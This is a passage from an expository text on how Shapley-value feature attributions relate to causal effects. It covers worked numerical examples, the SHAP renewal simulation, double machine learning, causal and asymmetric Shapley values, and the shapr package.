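$$D = -N + \varepsilon, \qquad Y = 2N + 0.5D + \eta ,$$

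where $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent noise terms with mean 0, $\varepsilon$ has variance 1, and everything follows a normal distribution. The sales staff give bigger discounts to people who need the product less. Each unit of discount raises the renewal score by 0.5. Need is a hidden confounder because it affects both the discount and renewal.

A model that sees only the discount has to guess the need from it. The variance of $D$ is 2 and its covariance with $N$ is −1, so the expected need of a customer with discount $d$ is $-d/2$. The best possible predictor is therefore

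$$f(d) = E[Y \mid D = d] = 2\left(-\frac{d}{2}\right) + 0.5d = -0.5d .$$

For a customer with a discount of 2, the output is −1 and the baseline is 0. The discount is the only feature, so its conditional, marginal and causal Shapley values all equal the whole difference, −1.

Suppose the company gives every customer a discount of 2. Customers' needs don't change and still average 0, so the average renewal score is $2 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$. The discount raises the average score by 1, but the explanation shows a fall of 1.

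Both numbers are right. Customers who received a discount of 2 in the past had an average need of −1, which lowered their renewal score by 2 points, and the discount raised it by 1. Without the discount, their average score would have been −2.

The company wanted to know about $Y$ but divided up $f$ instead. More data would not fix this error, because $f$ is already the exact conditional expectation. A different value function for $f$ would not help either, because, as with the hotels, there is no other feature to fill in. The do-Shapley value does concern $Y$, and it is 1, but the company cannot calculate it from records that contain only discounts and renewals.

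### Ten thousand simulated customers

The documentation of the SHAP software contains a fuller version of this example. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP co-creator Scott Lundberg, simulated 10,000 subscribers and trained a model to predict who would renew. They used XGBoost, which builds a model out of many small decision trees, and gave it eight features: the discount, advertising spending on the customer, monthly usage, time since the last upgrade, bugs reported, sales calls, other interactions with the customer, and the state of the regional economy. They withheld how much the customer needed the product and how many bugs the customer had run into, although both also shaped the data.

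The customers were simulated, so the simulation could be run again with one feature fixed at a chosen value to see how renewals changed. The true effects measured this way were compared with the SHAP values. The discount, advertising and bug reports had the highest SHAP importance, but when read as causal effects, the SHAP values for all three either had the wrong direction or indicated an effect that did not exist.

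| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, higher predicted renewal | None | Hidden need and hidden bugs |
| Discount | Larger discount, lower predicted renewal | Small increase | Hidden need |
| Advertising | More spending, higher predicted renewal | None | Overlap with measured causes, plus regularization |
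| Sales calls | Increase, but too small | Increase | Credit shared with interactions |
| Economy | Better economy, higher predicted renewal | Increase | No material difference |

Customers who need the product use it more, so they encounter more bugs, and they also report a larger share of the bugs they encounter. Because these customers also renew more often, bug reports help predict renewal, and a forecaster is right to use them. In the simulation, however, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one slightly lowers the chance of it. Dillon and colleagues ask the reader to imagine telling the chief of engineering to add bugs, advice that would make sense only if bugs increased renewal.

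The explanation of the discount misleads in the same way as the one in the invented example. Unlike a bug report, a discount does affect renewal, but staff tend to offer discounts to customers who might not renew, and this outweighs the discount's effect and reverses the sign of the association.

Unlike discounts, advertising has only observed confounders. In the simulation, the company spends more on advertising to customers who use the product heavily or have upgraded recently, and the data include both features. Once usage and upgrade date are known, ad spending gives no further information about renewal, so an ideal predictor would ignore it. XGBoost used it because of regularization, a preference in training for simpler models over complicated ones that fit slightly better. That preference favours using ad spending because it summarises two causes in one feature. The advertising error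 should therefore shrink with more data and a more flexible model, whereas the discount error would remain even in the best model trained on these features.

The advertising result is also the most dangerous of the three. It is implausible that bugs please customers, so that finding prompts a second look. A marketing department already expects advertising to raise renewals, so it may accept that finding without checking. As Dillon and colleagues point out, the company might discover the mistake only after it had spent the money.

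Sales calls lead to further interactions, which raise renewal, and the model divides the joint effect between the two features. This problem is not confounding. When Dillon and colleagues retrained the model on sales calls alone, the SHAP values came closer to the true effect. This helped because the simulation assigns sales calls at random. Training on advertising alone would have made the error for advertising worse, since usage and upgrades would then have been hidden too. Whether to include a second feature thus depends on whether it is a cause or a consequence of the first, and a correlation between them isn't enough to tell which.

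The explanation shows the economy's effect correctly because the simulation draws the economy independently of every other cause of renewal. No confounder can therefore distort its association with renewal, and the model can't use another feature in its place. Dillon and colleagues check for such substitutes by grouping features according to how much of their information about renewal overlaps, and the economy is among the last to join any group. This check covers only measured features, so ruling out hidden confounders requires some knowledge of how the data arose.

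### Double machine learning

Since the confounders of advertising are in the data, a method designed for causal effects can remove their influence. Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning, which Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, developed for estimating one effect in the presence of many control variables. Write $T$ for the feature whose effect is in question and $W$ for the controls. In the simplest version,

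$$Y = \theta T + g(W) + U, \qquad T = m(W) + V ,$$

where $U$ and $V$ are noise and $\theta$ is the effect of one unit of $T$. The functions $g$ and $m$ can be as complicated as one likes. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict $T$ from $W$, and keep the residual, which is the part of $T$ that the model fails to predict.
2. Train a second model to predict $Y$ from $W$, and keep that residual too.
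3. Fit a line that predicts the second residual from the first. Its slope is the estimate of $\theta$.

Suppose the company in the invented example started to record need. The best prediction of the discount from need is $-N$, which leaves the residual $\varepsilon$. The best prediction of renewal from need is $2N - 0.5N = 1.5N$, which leaves $0.5\varepsilon + \eta$. Regressing the second residual on the first gives a slope of 0.5, which is the true effect. This slope measures how renewal varies with the part of the discount that is unrelated to need.

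A single flexible model that includes $T$ and $W$ together could in principle give the same answer. In practice, regularization distorts its estimate of $g$, which biases its estimate of $\theta$. With two sets of residuals, this bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so if each error is a tenth, the product is a hundredth. Chernozhukov and colleagues also use cross-fitting to guard against overfitting. They train the two models on one half of the data, calculate the residuals on the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. In their simulation with random forests, the ordinary estimator was badly biased, while the double estimator was centred near the true value.

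With the other seven features as controls, the method gave a p-value of 0.85 for advertising. If advertising had no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur 85% of the time. The data therefore contain no evidence of an effect, which agrees with the simulation's true value of zero. In a real company, the same p-value would not rule out a small effect that the data were too noisy to reveal.

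Dillon and colleagues then applied the method to the discount, again controlling for the other seven features, and estimated a large *negative* effect. The slope has a causal meaning only if nothing outside the controls affects both $T$ and $Y$, and here the hidden need affects both. Double machine learning can deal with regularization and measured confounders, but it cannot adjust for an unrecorded variable.

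It would help if discounts varied for reasons unrelated to need, which the company could arrange by assigning them at random. If it cannot, Dillon and colleagues mention partial substitutes, such as randomly nudging some customers towards a product feature by email, introducing a change for different groups at different times, or comparing customers just above and just below a cut-off.

### Credit and conditional independence

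Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, tested mathematically whether these failures come from hidden variables and imperfect training, in which case a good enough model with complete data would give the most credit to the real causes. They assumed that the models were ideal, that every relevant variable was measured, and that faithfulness held. Faithfulness means that two variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it, and never because two effects happen to cancel.

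Their Shapley values divide up a model's accuracy over a whole dataset rather than a single prediction. The value of a coalition, $m(S)$, is how well the features in $S$ predict the outcome. The formula is otherwise the same, so each feature's share averages the gains $m(S \cup \{i\}) - m(S)$. A gain is zero exactly when feature $i$ is conditionally independent of the outcome given $S$, meaning that $i$ adds no information about the outcome once $S$ is known.

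These individual gains do contain causal information. Ma and Tourani prove that a feature has a positive gain for *every* coalition if and only if it is a direct cause or a direct effect of the outcome, so a single zero gain rules out a direct link. The result doesn't distinguish causes from effects, and it fails when common causes are missing from the data. For example, bug reports remain informative about renewal whichever other measured features are known, even though the two have no direct link.

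The Shapley value averages the gains, and the average loses most of this information. In Ma and Tourani's first example, three independent features $A$, $B$ and $C$, each with variance 4, cause the outcome:

$$Y = A + B + C + \text{noise}, \qquad S = A + B + C + \text{other noise},$$

where both noise terms also have variance 4. The feature $S$ is neither a cause nor an effect of $Y$. It resembles $Y$ because the two have the same causes. If $m$ is the share of the outcome's variance that a linear regression explains, the values are as follows.

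| Causes already known | Without $S$ | With $S$ | Gain from $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9/16 | 9/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Two | 1/2 | 5/8 | 1/8 |
| All three | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

In a random ordering of four features, $S$ is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so its share is the plain average of the last column:

$$\phi_S = \tfrac14\left(\tfrac{9}{16} + \tfrac13 + \tfrac18 + 0\right) \approx 0.255 .$$

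The three real causes split the rest of the 3/4, at about 0.165 each. The feature with no influence on the outcome gets the largest share, although a model with all three causes would predict just as well without it. It gets credit because it helps predict the outcome in smaller coalitions, where some of the causes are missing.

In the second example, a feature affects the outcome only through two others, but its share is about 0.22, while the two direct causes get about 0.09 each. This is less troubling because an indirect cause is still a cause, but ranking features by Shapley value also fails to order them by how directly they affect the outcome.

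Ma and Tourani say both results show that such cases exist, and they leave open how common these cases are in real data. They also remark in a footnote that nobody had reason to expect explanations of supervised learning models to reflect causes, since supervised learning isn't guaranteed to find causal relationships. Their examples also show that the problem remains even when estimation is perfect and measurement is complete.

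An explanation can mislead about what causes the outcome even when the model is highly accurate. In *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) generated data from a known causal graph and fitted a linear model with five features that explained 94% of the variance in the outcome. Three of the features do not cause the outcome, yet all five weights are between 0.32 and 0.35 in absolute value (one is negative). Marginal Shapley values for a linear model scale with its weights, so the explanation would not distinguish the non-causes from the causes.

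### Real causes with no credit

If averaging gives credit to redundant features, one remedy is to stop averaging. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, replace the average gain with the smallest one. They illustrate this with the chain

$$X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y ,$$

in which each variable equals the one before it plus independent noise. In units of explained variance, the ordinary Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. The smallest gains are 0, 0 and 1, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ add nothing for someone who knows $X_3$. Only $X_3$ survives, which is the right answer for choosing the inputs to a forecast.

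A zero attribution for $X_1$ would mislead someone choosing what to change, because raising $X_1$ by one unit raises $X_2$, then $X_3$, and then $Y$ by one unit. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) uses a chain of this kind to show that a feature can be irrelevant to prediction, given the other features, and still be a cause. *FADO* (2026) compares causal effects with TreeSHAP importance and includes a similar case, in which an upstream feature that affects the outcome only through another feature has a real effect but low importance. So a small or zero attribution is no better evidence that a feature has no effect than a large one is that it has one.

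### When an attribution does match an effect

Some attributions are effects, as the economy feature shows, and the conditions can be stated precisely. Zhao and Hastie start from the partial dependence plot, an older tool that shows a model's average output as one feature varies while the others keep their values from the data. For a single feature $X_j$, the plot's height at $x_j$ is the marginal value function $v(\{j\})$. It also has the same form as the formula that gave the effect of warm weather on hotel occupancy, with all the other features in the place of the season:

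$$E[f(x_j, X_{\text{rest}})] = \sum_{x_{\text{rest}}} E[Y \mid x_j, x_{\text{rest}}]\;p(x_{\text{rest}}) = E[Y \mid do(X_j = x_j)] .$$

The first equality requires the model's output to equal the true average outcome for every combination of values in the sum. The model must therefore fit well, and the data must contain enough cases of each value of $X_j$ with each setting of the other features. The advertising example does not meet this requirement because regularization distorted the model.

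The second equality requires the other features to satisfy Pearl's back-door criterion. They must block every non-causal path between $X_j$ and the outcome, which in simple cases means including all the confounders, and they must not include anything that $X_j$ affects. The discount and bug reports fail the first condition, and sales calls fail the second. Dillon and colleagues suggest that when in doubt it is generally safer to control for a feature, because an unnecessary control tends to hide real effects, while leaving out a necessary one tends to produce false ones. That is reasonable advice for possible confounders, but controlling for a collider can create a false association.

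Shapley values need one more condition because they also average over larger coalitions. If $X_j$ does not interact with other features in the model, it adds the same amount to every coalition, and its marginal Shapley value is the effect of setting it to $x_j$ compared with its usual range of values. If it does interact, its Shapley value averages effects measured at different settings of the other features and may not match the effect of any single intervention.

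The invented company can meet all these conditions by recording need. The best model is then $f(n, d) = 2n + 0.5d$. For a typical customer with a discount of 2, whose need is −1, the output is still −1. The marginal shares are now −2 for need and +1 for the discount, and +1 is the discount's true effect. The choice of value function matters again, because the *conditional* share of the discount is −0.25. Conditioning on a large discount still lowers the expected need, so the discount's share includes part of need's negative contribution.

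If the other features include consequences of $X_j$, the result may still be causal in a narrower sense. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects on the model's output, meaning the effect of changing one feature while the others keep their earlier values. A direct effect can have the opposite sign to the total effect. Zhao and Hastie found this in house prices from 506 suburban areas of Boston. Prices rose with distance from the city's employment centres, perhaps because crime was lower further out. With crime and the other features held fixed, a random forest predicted *higher* prices close to the centres. Someone deciding where to build needs to know how prices change with distance when the other features change too, but Shapley values for the forest would tend to reflect the pattern with those features held fixed. Zhao and Hastie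 add that the causal assumptions in their examples rest on their own subjective judgment.

Randomization removes the need for most of that judgment. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if chance alone decides a feature's value, the feature is associated with the outcome if and only if it affects the outcome. They also assume that every value of interest actually occurs, and that the outcome recorded for a person who happened to have a value is the one that would have followed from setting it. But the theorem concerns the feature's overall association with the outcome, not its share of the prediction in a model with other features. The simulated sales calls were random, but their SHAP values were still too small because the model also included features that the calls affected.

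An analyst can check two of these conditions, the model's fit and the spread of the data, from the data alone, but generally needs outside knowledge or an experiment to tell whether a confounder is missing or which of two features causes the other. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a clinical study of fertility treatment, warns that the high SHAP importance of embryo quality is not evidence that improving it would change the chance of a live birth. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes further and argues that associational attributions can at best suggest hypotheses. That is too strict when the feature was randomized and the model fits well and excludes the feature's consequences, but it fairly describes most attributions from records collected without a causal question in mind.

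## How do causal relations among features change the attributions?

Suppose the subscription company knows that its sales staff give bigger discounts to customers who need the product less. Marginal Shapley values do not account for this link, and conditional values use it in both directions. Causal Shapley values use it only in the causal direction, so changing a customer's need changes the discount, but not the reverse.

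Heskes and colleagues obtain these values by putting an intervention into the value function,

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \sum_{x_{\text{rest}}} f(x_S, x_{\text{rest}})\; p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid do(X_S = x_S)) ,$$

and keeping Shapley's formula. The total to share out is still the model's output minus its average.

Janzing and colleagues started from the same expression but arrived at marginal values, because they set the number in a program's input field. Heskes and colleagues deliberately drop the distinction between that number and the real feature. If they set the season to winter, the temperature falls, and the model receives the lower temperature. The two readings are easy to confuse. Heskes and colleagues published their work at the NeurIPS conference, where one referee at first could not find a clear definition of the new values and thought it obvious that conditioning by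 intervention meant using the marginal distribution.

### The same data under four graphs

Let the model be $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_2$, which does not depend on its first input. Both features have mean zero, and when $X_1 = x_1$ the second feature averages $0.5x_1$. The case to explain is $x = (2, 3)$, where the model's output is 6 and the baseline is 0.

Most of the calculation is the same for every kind of Shapley value. With no features known, $v(\emptyset) = 0$. Once $x_2$ is fixed at 3 the output is 6, so $v(\{2\}) = v(\{1,2\}) = 6$. Only $v(\{1\})$ is open, and the shares are

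$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left[v(\{1\}) - 0\right] + \tfrac12\left[6 - 6\right] = \tfrac12 v(\{1\}), \qquad \phi_2 = 6 - \tfrac12 v(\{1\}) .$$

The marginal calculation leaves $X_2$ at its usual mean of zero, so $v(\{1\}) = 0$ and the shares are $(0, 6)$. The conditional calculation uses the mean of $X_2$ when $X_1$ is 2, which is 1, so $v(\{1\}) = 2$ and the shares are $(1, 5)$. Neither calculation uses a causal graph.

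For causal values, $v(\{1\})$ depends on whether *setting* $X_1$ to 2 would change $X_2$. Heskes and colleagues compare four graphs that could all have produced the same data.

| Causal graph | Example | Mean of $X_2$ after setting $X_1 = 2$ | Causal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ causes $X_2$ | Season and temperature, in a model of bicycle rentals | 1 | (1, 5) |
| $X_2$ causes $X_1$ | Temperature and season, in a model of hotel occupancy | 0 | (0, 6) |
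| A hidden cause drives both | Obesity and sleep apnoea with a shared genetic cause, in a model of hours slept | 0 | (0, 6) |
| Each acts on the other | Obesity and sleep apnoea that worsen each other | 1 | (1, 5) |

The model and the data are identical in all four rows.

The explanations differ more when the model uses both features. Take $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ at $x = (1, 2)$ again, with variances of one and a correlation of 0.5. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$, the output of 8 divides into 2.75 for $X_1$ and 5.25 for $X_2$. If $X_2$ causes $X_1$, it divides into 1 and 7. A hidden common cause gives the marginal values, 2 and 6, and mutual influence gives the conditional values, 1.75 and 6.25.

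### Direct and indirect effects

When feature $i$ joins a coalition $S$, two things can change at once. The model receives the actual value $x_i$ where it previously received draws of $X_i$. The features that are still absent may also shift, because $X_i$ affects them. Heskes and colleagues separate the two changes with an intermediate step, in which the model already receives $x_i$ but the other absent features keep their old distribution. Writing $R$ for those other features,

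$$
\begin{aligned}
v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) ={}& \underbrace{E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)] - E[f(x_S, X_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)]}_{\text{direct effect}} \\
&+ \underbrace{E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S, x_i)] - E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)]}_{\text{indirect effect}} .
\end{aligned}
$$

The intermediate expectation is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels and the total is unchanged. Averaging each line over all orderings splits a feature's share into a direct part and an indirect part.

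In the marginal calculation, $X_R$ has the same distribution no matter how the other features are set. The two terms in the second line are therefore equal, and the indirect effect is always zero. Marginal values include only direct effects, which is why the smoking gene in Basu's example received no credit.

In the example where $X_1$ causes $X_2$, $X_1$'s share of 1 is all indirect and $X_2$'s share of 5 is all direct. Conditional values can be split the same way, with observation in place of intervention, but calling the parts "effects" can be wrong. $X_1$ still gets an "indirect effect" of 1 when a hidden variable causes both features, even though setting $X_1$ would not change $X_2$.

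The direct and indirect parts can also have opposite signs. Suppose the subscription company records need, so that the best model is $f(n, d) = 2n + 0.5d$, and consider the customer with a need of −1 and a discount of 2. The output is −1 and the baseline is 0. If need joins first, its direct effect is −2. Setting need to −1 also raises the expected discount from 0 to 1, which adds an indirect effect of 0.5. If need joins after the discount, it has only the direct effect of −2. Averaging over the two orders gives need a share of −1.75 (−2 direct and 0.25 indirect), and the discount gets the remaining 0.75.

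The discount's true effect, however, is 1, the same as its marginal value. Its causal value is smaller because the customer's low need caused part of the discount. Part of the discount's effect is therefore credited to need, and since the shares must add up to −1, that amount is subtracted from the discount's share. Need's causal value also differs from its total effect, since lowering need to −1 and letting the discount respond changes the expected output by $-2 + 0.5 = -1.5$.

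Heskes and colleagues say each contribution is meant to estimate the feature's total effect. That is accurate when the feature joins first, but the Shapley value also averages over orderings in which other features are already fixed. Someone who wants the total effect of one feature on the output can calculate $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$ without averaging over orderings.

### Calculating from a partial causal order

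Given a complete causal graph with no hidden common causes, the distribution after an intervention follows directly from the data:

$$p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid do(X_S = x_S)) = \prod_{j \notin S} p(x_j \mid x_{\text{pa}(j)}) ,$$

where $\text{pa}(j)$ stands for the direct causes of feature $j$. Each absent feature follows its usual distribution given its causes, whether someone set those causes or the calculation drew them. A feature that someone has set tells us nothing about its own causes.

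Few people could draw the full causal graph for a real dataset, so Heskes and colleagues instead have the user sort the features into groups and put the groups in causal order. Features in earlier groups may affect those in later groups. For each group, the user also decides what explains any association that the earlier groups do not account for. It can be a hidden common cause, in which case setting one feature does not change the others in the group, or the features acting on one another, in which case it does. The result is a chain graph, with arrows between groups and undirected lines within them.

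The formula then has one factor for each group $\tau$:

$$p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid do(X_S = x_S)) = \prod_{\tau\ \text{confounded}} p(x_{\tau,\text{rest}} \mid x_{\text{pa}(\tau)}) \prod_{\tau\ \text{interacting}} p(x_{\tau,\text{rest}} \mid x_{\text{pa}(\tau)},\, x_{\tau,S}) .$$

Here $x_{\tau,S}$ are the group's known features, $x_{\tau,\text{rest}}$ are its absent ones, and $x_{\text{pa}(\tau)}$ are the features in the groups that affect it. The two kinds of factor differ only in whether the known members of a group influence the absent members. To estimate $v(S)$, a program goes through the groups in causal order, drawing the absent features of each, and then runs the model on the completed row. It repeats this many times and averages the outputs.

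When all the features are in one group and the group is confounded, the formula reduces to $p(x_{\text{rest}})$ and causal values become marginal values. If the features in the group interact, the formula reduces to $p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S)$ and causal values become conditional values. Reading marginal values as effects of real features therefore assumes that no feature affects any other, while reading conditional values that way assumes that all the features affect each other.

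Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) listed the need for causal reasoning as one of the complications of trying to repair Shapley explanations. Rozenfeld replies that leaving out the causal structure only replaces explicit assumptions with implicit ones. Rozenfeld is right when the explanations are used to make claims about the world.

The chain-graph formula assumes that hidden common causes can link features within a group but not across groups. If a hidden common cause links an earlier group to a later one, the formula treats the resulting association as an effect of the earlier group on the later one.

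The option for mutual interaction is also narrower than its name suggests. It equates setting a feature with observing it. That holds for a process that keeps redrawing each feature given the current values of the others until it settles down, but not for every feedback loop. Suppose

$$X_1 = 0.5X_2 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_2 = 0.5X_1 + \varepsilon_2 ,$$

with independent noise terms of equal variance. Setting $X_1$ to 1 replaces the first equation, and $X_2$ then averages 0.5. Among cases where $X_1$ merely happens to be 1, $X_2$ averages 0.8, because a high $X_1$ is partly the result of a high $X_2$. If obesity and sleep apnoea influence each other in this way, the interaction option overstates the effect of one on the other.

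### Bicycle rentals in Washington

The main experiment by Heskes and colleagues uses daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained an XGBoost model on 80% of the days and explained its outputs for the rest. The model has seven features: the number of days since the start of 2011 (the trend), the cosine and sine of the time of year, the temperature, the "feeling" temperature, the wind speed and the humidity. In the causal order, they put the trend first, the two seasonal features second and the four weather features last. They treated the seasonal features as confounded, and the weather features as interacting because they had no clear idea how these affect one another.

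The marginal values attributed the summer peak and the winter trough almost entirely to temperature. The causal values attributed much more to the season, because the season affects the temperature in this graph.

They then picked two days in 2012 with nearly the same temperature and prediction: 10 October, at 13 degrees Celsius with 6,117 predicted rentals, and 3 December, at 13.27 degrees with 6,241. (The first day is 9 October in the code behind the current version of the example and in co-author Bucur's slides, *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*.) The marginal values explained both days in almost the same way, mainly by temperature. Heskes and colleagues find this counterintuitive because 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

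In the model $f = 2x_2$, causal values can differ between two days with the same temperature. Let $X_1$ be the season, with higher numbers for warmer times of year, and let it cause the temperature $X_2$. The day $(2, 3)$ has causal values of 1 for the season and 5 for the temperature. The day $(-2, 3)$, which has the same temperature in a colder season, has causal values of −1 and 7. The temperature gets more credit on the second day because it is further above what is expected for the season. The marginal values are 0 and 6 on both days.

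Heskes and colleagues also calculated asymmetric values, which average only over orderings that put causes first, and these gave the season most of the credit. They considered the causal values, which fell between the two extremes, the most sensible. But their comparison left out the ordinary conditional values. In *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, Olsen repeated the example with all the variants and found that the conditional values for the two days were extremely similar to the causal ones.

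The bicycle experiment therefore shows that accounting for the link between season and temperature matters, but not that the direction of causation does. The reason may be that the model made little direct use of season, as the season's small marginal values suggest. When a model makes little direct use of the cause, conditional and causal values nearly coincide, as they do at $(1, 5)$ in the two-feature example. A model that relied heavily on both features would have been a better test, because the conditional value of temperature would then include credit for the information it carries about the season, and the causal value would not.

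In Olsen's code, the two seasonal features are a cosine and a sine of the day count, which is the trend feature. No intervention could change the cosine while leaving the sine and the day count as they were. Setting the three separately makes the model evaluate dates that do not exist, the same fault that critics found in marginal values. The software can treat several features as one player, which would be the natural way to handle a date.

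The referees of Heskes and colleagues' paper were also dissatisfied with the experiment. One objected that a plot of two features on two days was weak evidence. Another asked why the season got less credit from causal values than from asymmetric ones when the temperatures were almost equal. The area chair, who summarised the reviews, asked for more complex cases in which giving all the credit to the root cause would be wrong.

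The paper's supplement includes a second real example, a neural network that predicts dementia or mild cognitive impairment from age, sex, education, a genetic marker and three measurements of the brain's condition. The marginal and causal values were quite similar because the features depend only weakly on one another. Before putting effort into drawing a causal graph, a user can check whether the features are dependent enough for it to matter.

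### The shapr package

Heskes and colleagues calculated their values with a modified early version of shapr, an R package from the Norwegian Computing Center. The package can now calculate causal values without modification. *Prediction Explanation with Dependence-Aware Shapley Values* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2026), the manual for version 1.0.8, released in January 2026, lists two settings that determine which values a user gets.

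| Shapley values | `causal_ordering` | `confounding` |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional (the default) | Empty | Empty |
| Marginal | Empty | TRUE |
| Causal | The groups, in causal order | TRUE or FALSE for each group |

A third setting, `asymmetric`, restricts the orderings and is off by default. A user who supplies a causal order but leaves `confounding` empty gets conditional values, not causal ones. This mistake is easy to make because the user may assume that supplying the order is enough.

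In Olsen's bicycle example, when the coalition contains only the cosine of the time of year, the program first draws the trend from its overall distribution, then the sine given the trend, and finally all four weather features given the three date features. It does not use the known cosine to draw the sine, because the user declared the group containing both features confounded.

Such chains of draws take time to compute. In a run from September 2026, explaining 144 days took about 30 seconds for causal values and 11 for conditional ones. Part of the difference comes from the settings, because the causal run used all 128 coalitions and the conditional run stopped after 70.

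The code that Heskes and colleagues released assumed that the features follow a joint normal distribution, which poorly describes features such as the cosine of a date. Olsen and the other developers of the shapr package have since added methods for skewed, categorical and other irregular data. The package's regression methods are still unavailable for causal values because they predict the model's output directly from the known features, without drawing the absent ones, and so estimate the output expected after *observing* the known features. *shapr* (2025), the paper that introduces the software, describes the package's main focus as conditional values and reports that Python users can call the same functions through a wrapper named shaprpy.

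### Causal values still explain the model

Despite their name, causal Shapley values still divide the model's output among the features, so a feature can have a nonzero value without affecting the real outcome. In the holiday town, for example, warm weather had a causal value of 12 but no effect on the hotels.

In *Socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19*, Banerjee, Paul and colleagues (2022) asked which social and economic conditions were causally connected to the spread of the disease in American counties. They trained boosted decision trees to predict case rates from census data and ranked the features by causal Shapley values. In the north-eastern states during the first half of 2020, the share of non-white residents ranked first by a wide margin, followed by commuting time and population density, and Banerjee and colleagues call these the most important causes.

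They based their causal order on judgments about how the features affect one another, for instance that counties with more non-white residents tend to have higher unemployment. They concede that such choices are quite subjective. When they shuffled the groups of features into 20 orders, the importance of the top three features stayed about the same, while that of the less important features varied more.

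That is useful evidence that the ranking doesn't depend heavily on the chosen order. It cannot show that the top features caused infections, because the attributions explain the same model whichever order is used. If non-white residents were more likely to live in places the virus reached early, for reasons missing from the census data, the trees would use the non-white share of the population as a predictor, and every version of the calculation would attribute part of the prediction to it.

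### Does the method match human intuition?

Heskes and colleagues justify causal Shapley values partly by how people explain things, using three ideas from psychology and philosophy. They ran no user study and say such studies are still needed.

Norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986, holds that people explain an event by contrasting it with a more normal alternative. It seems natural to compare a mild December day with an ordinary one, and causal values provide that comparison. But on the two days in the experiment, conditional values provide practically the same comparison, so norm theory gives no reason to prefer causal values. The theory may also not apply to this kind of case, because in some experiments with chains of causes, people favoured a cause that broke a rule but not one that was merely unusual, and a mild December day breaks no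 rule.

Heskes and colleagues trace the second idea, that people judge causes by considering several possible scenarios, to the philosopher David Lewis. They take the scenarios to be the different orders in which the features could be set, which would justify averaging over those orders. One referee found this step entirely confusing and asked why imagining alternatives should correspond to averaging over orderings. *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) argues that people pick out causes by imagining how things might have gone otherwise. The referee's objection is still a good one, because the alternatives in such theories are different states of affairs, such as a forest without the lightning strike, while an order like "season first, then temperature" is a sequence of steps in a calculation.

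The third idea concerns events that unfold in time. Heskes and colleagues cite the psychologist Barbara Spellman for a tendency to credit or blame the root cause, which would favour asymmetric values. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *When contributions make a difference*, instead describe Spellman's model as predicting that people give the most credit to the event that most changes the probability of the outcome, which may be the first or the last. They also mention a case the model gets wrong. If someone swallows a deadly poison and then dies in a car crash, people name the crash as the cause of death, although the poison had already made death almost certain.

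Gerstenberg and Lagnado's experiment allows a rough comparison with Shapley values. They asked 41 people to rate the credit or blame due to each member of three-person teams, whose athletes performed in turn. A team qualified if its scores added up to at least 15. Suppose each athlete scores 8, so the team has qualified before the third one starts. If a coalition is worth 1 when its members' scores add up to at least 15 and 0 otherwise, the Shapley value, which averages over all orders, gives each athlete a third of the credit. Using only the actual order gives all the credit to the second athlete.

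In teams with equal scores that had already qualified, participants gave the third athlete 2.79 points less credit, on a ten-point scale, than the average for the first two. When the result was still open, the gap was 0.71 points. The timing mattered to participants, but they still gave credit for a performance that could no longer change the result.

In a second experiment, participants stopped discounting the third athlete's performance when they learned that the athletes didn't know one another's scores. Their judgments depended partly on what each athlete knew and on whether there was still a reason to try hard. Features such as season and temperature have no knowledge or motives, so even a good theory of how people divide credit within a team may not predict how they would divide a prediction among its features.

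## When one feature causes another, which gets the credit?

The model $f = 2x_2$, with $X_1$ causing $X_2$, outputs 6 for the case $(2, 3)$. When $X_1$ is 2, $X_2$ averages 1, so 1 of $X_2$'s 3 units comes from $X_1$ and the other 2 come from elsewhere. Because the model doubles $X_2$, 2 units of the output come from $X_1$ through $X_2$, and the other 4 are $X_2$'s own.

The 2 inherited units are hard to assign because they began with $X_1$ but reached the model through $X_2$. The causal graph shows this route but doesn't determine which feature should get the credit. Causal Shapley values split the units equally, which gives shares of 1 and 5. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, object that a cause then loses credit merely because its effect is also in the graph. Other rules give both units to the cause, give both to the effect, or count them in full for each.

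### Letting causes go first

Frye, Rowat and Feige, in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, still add the features one at a time, but they no longer treat all orders equally. Each order $\pi$ has a weight $w(\pi)$, the weights add up to 1, and

$$\phi_i = \sum_\pi w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(S_{\pi,i} \cup \{i\}) - v(S_{\pi,i})\bigr],$$

where $S_{\pi,i}$ contains the features that come before $i$ in that order. To favour root causes, they give equal weight to all orders in which known causes precede their effects, and no weight to the rest. Their value function is the conditional one.

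In the example, this leaves only one order. $X_1$ goes first and raises the expected output from 0 to 2, then $X_2$ raises it to 6, so $X_1$ gets 2 and $X_2$ gets 4.

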